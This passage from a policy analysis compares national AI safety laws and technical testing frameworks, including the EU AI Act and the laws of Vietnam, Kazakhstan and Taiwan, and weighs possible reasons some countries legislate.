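The British government responds that other parts of government deal with these problems. Kyle pointed to a programme that supports new methods for reducing bias, and to separate work on helping organisations adopt AI responsibly. One institute can sensibly specialise, and Britain's equality law applies to discrimination whether or not a company used AI. But whether this is enough depends on how strong the other protections are. A programme that helps researchers reduce bias does not help a person whom a biased system has already turned down for a job, though equality law might if that person can find out what happened.

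### Secrecy and censorship

GIGA argues that when governments treat AI as a national security matter, they and companies put strategic advantage and profit above public accountability. Civil society groups then lose influence. More than 40 of them wrote to the organisers of the Paris summit in February 2025 to ask for a formal role, but GIGA finds that policymakers and companies still largely ignore grassroots efforts.

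Recent events at the American testing centre support the complaint about secrecy. In June 2026, the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that officials at the centre have also been asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics fear that politics could alter or suppress its findings. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do this work. Others told AP that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

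A security body's findings can still be made public. Britain's institute has "security" in its name and works with the national cybersecurity agency, yet OpenAI and Anthropic have both published documents that list vulnerabilities it found in their models. A report on an unrepaired flaw could help an attacker, which justifies delaying publication until the developer has fixed the flaw, but not halting publication altogether. The American centre's silence therefore looks more like a political decision than a necessary result of treating AI as a security problem.

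The risk of censorship depends on how a law defines security. China's Cybersecurity Law lets officials police both networks and published content. A law that protects only the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems gives them much less power over what people publish. But the definition can expand. The GCSCC advises governments to include broader AI risks, such as disinformation, in their incident response plans. Preparing for a flood of fake emergency warnings is sensible, but a power to remove whatever officials call disinformation would be content control, even if a cybersecurity agency held it.

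Lutnick's complaint about censorship shows that opponents of the American government are not the only people with this worry. But he made the complaint to argue against regulation in general, and a duty to test whether a model can help someone make nerve agents doesn't restrict anyone's political opinions. Legislators could also use the political appeal of security to pass laws that impose safety duties. Cybersecurity Dive describes a bipartisan House bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that focuses on cyberattacks and fraud. But it would also require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and reports on their models' risks, and to have independent organisations check that they had done so.

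## What countries with both a binding law and a technical framework have in common

The February 2025 *Global Index for AI Safety* lists both a law and a framework for nine countries: Australia, China, Germany, Japan, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. (The main text names New Zealand instead of Singapore, one of several errors in the index.) If these countries share some advantage, a government that lacks a law or a framework might want to acquire that advantage first.

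Six of the nine countries had an AI safety institute or a similar body, compared with three of the other 31 (Argentina, Canada and France). Assigning nine institutes at random among the 40 countries would produce a gap this wide about once in 700 tries. Argentina is a doubtful case because the index's link for its institute leads to a government announcement about fighting cybercrime.

The safety institutes can't have caused most of the laws, because most are older. The first institutes date from November 2023, nine years after Japan passed its Basic Act on Cybersecurity and a few days after Britain passed its Online Safety Act. Institutes more plausibly lead to frameworks, since the British institute wrote Inspect and the Japanese one wrote the evaluation guide, but NIST's framework and Singapore's AI Verify both came out before their countries had an institute.

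The pattern also weakens if only laws about AI count. In February 2025, only China, France, Germany and the Netherlands had both such a law and a framework. Two of those four had an institute, compared with seven of the other 36.

The nine countries, along with Canada and France, had the eleven highest scores in the index. This proves little, because two of the six parts of the score directly measure a country's laws, frameworks and safety institutes. New Zealand, with one framework and no institute, ranked 21st.

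### The 17 countries in December 2026

The table below updates the index's list of 17 countries with at least one law or framework. A "yes" in the first column means a law in force requires somebody to prevent serious harm from an AI system's own behaviour or misuse, even if nobody has attacked the system. The last column shows whether any law or official rule gives the framework some force.

| Country | Binding law on AI safety | Security or content law only | Technical framework | Legal tie between them |
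|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | In part, through the online content standard | Yes, apart from that standard | New South Wales assessment framework | Only for state agencies |
| Canada | No | Yes | Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Only for federal departments |
| China | Yes, rules on AI services | No | Chatbot standard; AI Safety Governance Framework | Strong for the standard, none for the framework |
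| France | Yes, EU AI Act | No | EU Code of Practice; French self-assessment guide | For the Code only |
| Germany | Yes, EU AI Act | No | EU Code of Practice; German assessment catalogue | For the Code only |
| Japan | No, the AI promotion act has no penalties | Yes | Evaluation guide | None for the guide; separate checks for government suppliers |
| Malaysia | No | Yes | None, only ethics guidelines | None |
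| Netherlands | Yes, EU AI Act | No | EU Code of Practice; Dutch impact assessment | For the Code only |
| New Zealand | No | Yes | Algorithm impact assessment | None |
| Russia | No | Yes | None in the 2025 index | None |
| Saudi Arabia | No | Yes | A private company's assessments | None |
| Singapore | No | Yes | AI Verify | None |
| South Africa | No | Yes | None | None |
| South Korea | Yes, Basic Act on AI | No | AI Development Guide | Weak, the act encourages verification |
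| Thailand | No | Yes | None, only guidelines | None |
| United Kingdom | No | Yes | Inspect | None |
| United States | Yes, but only in state law | No | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Weak, through state laws |

Canada has had no general AI bill before Parliament since Bill C-27 died in January 2025. A Canadian expert interviewed by Schwab and colleagues did not expect the government to move towards a law covering all uses of AI, because its priority is to help companies commercialise the technology. The index also missed a Canadian framework. Since 2020, federal departments have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a scored questionnaire, before they use software to make or support decisions about people. The index did count similar documents from the Netherlands and New Zealand.

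The index left out the EU AI Act and a New Zealand act on harmful online communications, which are now the laws listed in the Dutch and New Zealand rows. The New Zealand government said in its 2025 AI strategy that it would rely on existing laws rather than write one for AI. Public bodies can choose whether to use the government's impact assessment.

Saudi Arabia's 2007 Anti-Cyber Crime Law punishes both people who break into computers and people who produce or send online material that offends public order, religious values or public morals. A hospital whose AI model recommended a fatal dose would not have broken either rule.

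Malaysia and Thailand have similar cybersecurity laws for critical organisations, and both governments have published advice on using AI responsibly. Both were also preparing AI laws in 2025, so their rows may be out of date if either has since passed one. South Africa has less in place. Schwab and colleagues searched its statutes, regulatory guidance and strategies and found nothing that dealt specifically with general-purpose AI. The government withdrew the only possible exception, a draft national AI policy, in April 2026.

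### Vietnam

Three places outside the index's 17 have recently passed AI statutes that work in different ways. Vietnam's took effect on 1 March 2026. *Vietnam's first standalone AI law*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that the statute replaced AI principles that legislators had passed only months earlier in a broader technology law.

VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a translation on the Vietnamese government's news portal, shows that the country's AI law is a safety law. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check data quality, keep logs and design the systems so that people can intervene. The duty to report serious incidents extends to events that create a risk of significant harm without causing it, so it may include some of the near misses that the EU and California leave out.

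The Vietnamese law also requires a high-risk system to pass a conformity assessment before it enters service, and the assessment must follow technical standards for AI where they exist. An implementing decree has applied since May 2026. It requires providers of high-risk systems to demonstrate conformity on matters including accuracy, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines concerning quality of service obligations*.

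The list of high-risk systems is narrower than the law's general definition, which covers any system that could significantly harm life or health. The law firm Morrison Foerster counts 46 systems on the list, of which 31 concern transport and only two concern health care, both of them surgical robots. A tool that recommends drug doses fits the general definition but is not on the list, so its provider might reasonably conclude that the high-risk duties do not apply. The provider could also ask the science ministry for guidance.

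Many entries in the Prime Minister of Vietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) apply only if the AI acts without a person's approval. A company could therefore take its product off the list by having a person approve each decision, even if that person never rejects one. The list also divides systems by who assesses them. A system that keeps aircraft apart without a controller's approval can be assessed by its provider, while one that automatically stops certain benefit payments on suspicion of fraud needs certification from an outside body. Aviation law probably adds its own checks, but the division does not seem to depend on the number of lives at risk.

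Vietnam has not yet had to show that the assessments work. A provider that launches a listed system in December 2026 has until 1 March 2027 to comply. Systems in health care, education and finance that were running before the list took effect have until 1 September 2027. Standards may be another problem. VietNamNet reported on a plan to write 17 AI standards in 2024 and 2025, and an official involved warned that without them Vietnam's standards could fall behind the technology.

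### Kazakhstan and Taiwan

Kazakhstan's law came into force on 18 January 2026 (Mammadov, 2026, *Kazakhstan adopts its first AI law*). Like Vietnam's law, it covers harm that occurs without an attacker. *On Artificial Intelligence* (Republic of Kazakhstan, 2025) requires owners of AI systems to identify the risks of normal use and foreseeable misuse, take measures against them, and update this work at least once a year. It also bans systems that manipulate people into harmful decisions.

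The law classifies risk in a way that comes from information security. A system's class depends on what would happen if its operation were disrupted or stopped. If a hospital's dosing model broke down for a day, doctors would look up doses in a reference book and little harm would result, so the owner, who does the classifying, might choose a low class. The model is more dangerous when it is running but giving wrong doses. A lawyer could argue that a wrong dose is a disruption, but that stretches the word's meaning.

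The strictest duties in Kazakhstan also concern security. High-risk systems that count as critical infrastructure must meet the same information security requirements as state systems. The lawyer Yekaterina Khamidullina adds that specialists must audit these systems. The audits follow the existing rules for information systems but also cover the quality and lawfulness of the training data and whether the system can do anything the law prohibits. Neither addition would require an auditor to test the doses. Kazakhstan's AI safety law is therefore tied to audits that mostly check information security.

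Taiwan has nearly the opposite arrangement. Its AI Basic Act, which legislators passed in December 2025, sets out principles and gives tasks to government bodies but puts few direct duties on companies. One task was to write a framework for classifying AI risks. Schwab and colleagues describe the framework, issued in 2026, as soft law that gives each sector's authorities a standing duty to classify risks across 15 domains. A company has new obligations only once the authority for its sector makes a rule.

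### How the group shrinks

Of the 17 countries in the index, 13 now have some relevant binding law and some technical framework. Far fewer of these have a law that covers AI safety, and fewer still have one that is also connected to the framework.

| Requirement | Countries that meet it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Any security, content or AI law, and any framework | All except Malaysia, Russia, South Africa and Thailand | 13 |
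| The law covers AI safety | China, France, Germany, Netherlands, South Korea, United States | 6 |
| The law and the framework have a strong tie | China, France, Germany, Netherlands | 4 |

The second row leaves out Australia, which would be its seventh country, because Australia's content standard covers only the worst kinds of illegal material. The row includes the United States because of California's SB 53, a state law, so the country would drop out if only national laws counted.

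The last row excludes South Korea and the United States because neither the Korean act nor SB 53 requires a company to meet a particular framework or justify an alternative. China's filing process and the EU's rules on the Code of Practice both require this in practice.

The four remaining countries have only two systems of law between them, because France, Germany and the Netherlands share the AI Act and the Code. The frameworks that the index lists for these three countries are not part of the connection. Neither system shows that a dosing tool is safe.

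Vietnam probably does not belong in the last row yet, although the wording of its law would place it there. The law's deadlines have not passed, and it is unclear how many of the planned AI standards are ready for assessors to use.

### Five possible causes

One way to look for what leads countries to adopt AI safety law is to compare the six that have it with the seven that have a framework but only security or content law (Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Kingdom). A condition that leads to AI safety law should be more common among the six.

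| Condition | Of the 6 with AI safety law | Of the 7 without it | A case that does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High national income | 5 | 7 | Vietnam has a demanding law and a low income |
| A leading AI developer | 2 | 0 | South Korea regulates developers without hosting a leading one |
| A state testing body | 5 | 5 | Britain tests advanced models but has no law requiring it |
| A national standards body | 6 | 7 | South Africa has one, but no AI law or framework |
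| EU membership or a free trade deal with the EU | 4 | 5 | Japan has a deal and no penalties in its AI act |

There are too few cases to establish a cause. The 17 countries represent only 15 independent decisions about AI law, because three of them share the EU's. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, so most combinations have no example. The index also selected countries that already had a law or a framework, and Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Taiwan are included because they passed statutes. The comparison can still rule out simple explanations, such as the idea that having a good testing institute naturally leads to a law.

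**National income** seems more closely linked to having a framework than to having a law. The four countries in the table without a framework all have lower incomes per person than the 12 rich countries with one, and China is the only country outside the rich group that has one. This makes sense because a government needs specialists and computing power to design tests, but it can pass a statute without either. Vietnam, with an annual income of roughly US$5,000 per person, requires an assessment before a high-risk system goes into use. Britain and Japan are far richer but have no comparable rule for AI. The larger surveys also find that richer countries are better prepared overall.

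**Home-grown developers** give a government companies to regulate, but also a reason to hold back. China and the United States have regulated theirs anyway. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, whose models fall below the threshold that Schwab and colleagues use for the most capable. During negotiations over the AI Act in 2023, France joined Germany and Italy in arguing for lighter rules on such models. Canada still relies on a voluntary code.

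The *Global Index for AI Safety* lists Google DeepMind as a British company, but Schwab and colleagues place Britain among the jurisdictions without a leading developer. If DeepMind counts as British, Britain has a leading developer but no law on AI safety.

**State testing bodies** are almost equally common in both groups. Germany and Australia have set up safety institutes since the index came out, so all nine of its countries except Saudi Arabia now have one. Australia still has no general duty on developers, and Germany's duties come from the EU. Britain has a testing body but few binding rules. Schwab and colleagues found 16 British instruments on general-purpose AI, but only two are binding, and each of those covers a single sector. South Korea has five instruments, including a statute and a decree that apply to AI across the economy.

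A testing body could make a law less likely if ministers can cite it as evidence that they are already dealing with the problem. It could also help legislators by showing them which tests work. The British case fits the first possibility, but the EU's does not, because the EU set up its AI Office to enforce the AI Act as well as to test models.

**An established standards system** cannot explain the difference, because every country in the table has a national standards body. Vietnam has nearly 13,000 national standards, according to the US International Trade Administration's *Vietnam Country Commercial Guide*, but its assessors need standards specific to AI. The EU has long experience with product standards, but it postponed its rules for high-risk AI partly because the AI standards were not ready.

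Standards bodies probably matter more for linking law to technical framework. China's chatbot tests came from a standards committee that already worked under the internet regulator's guidance. In the EU, product laws had relied on harmonised standards for decades before the AI Act, so legislators could reuse the arrangement. Secondary rules also help link law to framework, but they are rare. Among 101 instruments, Schwab and colleagues found only one binding regulation made under a general AI statute, South Korea's decree.

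**Trade with the EU** is the most plausible common factor. IAPP calls Vietnam's law a clear case of the "Brussels effect", in which other countries adopt EU rules, often because their companies have to follow them anyway. Vietnam's risk classes and conformity assessments resemble the AI Act's. Vietnam and South Korea both have free trade deals with the EU, but so do Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore and Britain, and none of those five has a similar law.

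Close trade ties can also remove the need for a national law. Schwab and colleagues found only one Swiss instrument on general-purpose AI, and it isn't binding. The experts who reviewed the Swiss findings attributed this to Switzerland's reliance on the EU's AI Act, which already applies to companies that sell into the EU. A Swiss company with customers in Germany has to comply regardless of Swiss law, but a hospital that buys a product sold only in Switzerland gets less protection.

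Governments have also copied the EU selectively. Schwab and colleagues found that they have adopted its category of high-risk uses, but that none except South Korea has adopted its separate category for general-purpose models. This is consistent with these governments' lack of power over the companies that train the models.

None of the five conditions accounts for timing. Canada's Bill C-27, which would have put legal duties on companies, lapsed when a parliamentary session ended. The country's income, developers, standards body and trade with Europe were much the same before and after. If the session had lasted longer, Canada might now be in the group with an AI safety law, and its national characteristics would seem to explain why.
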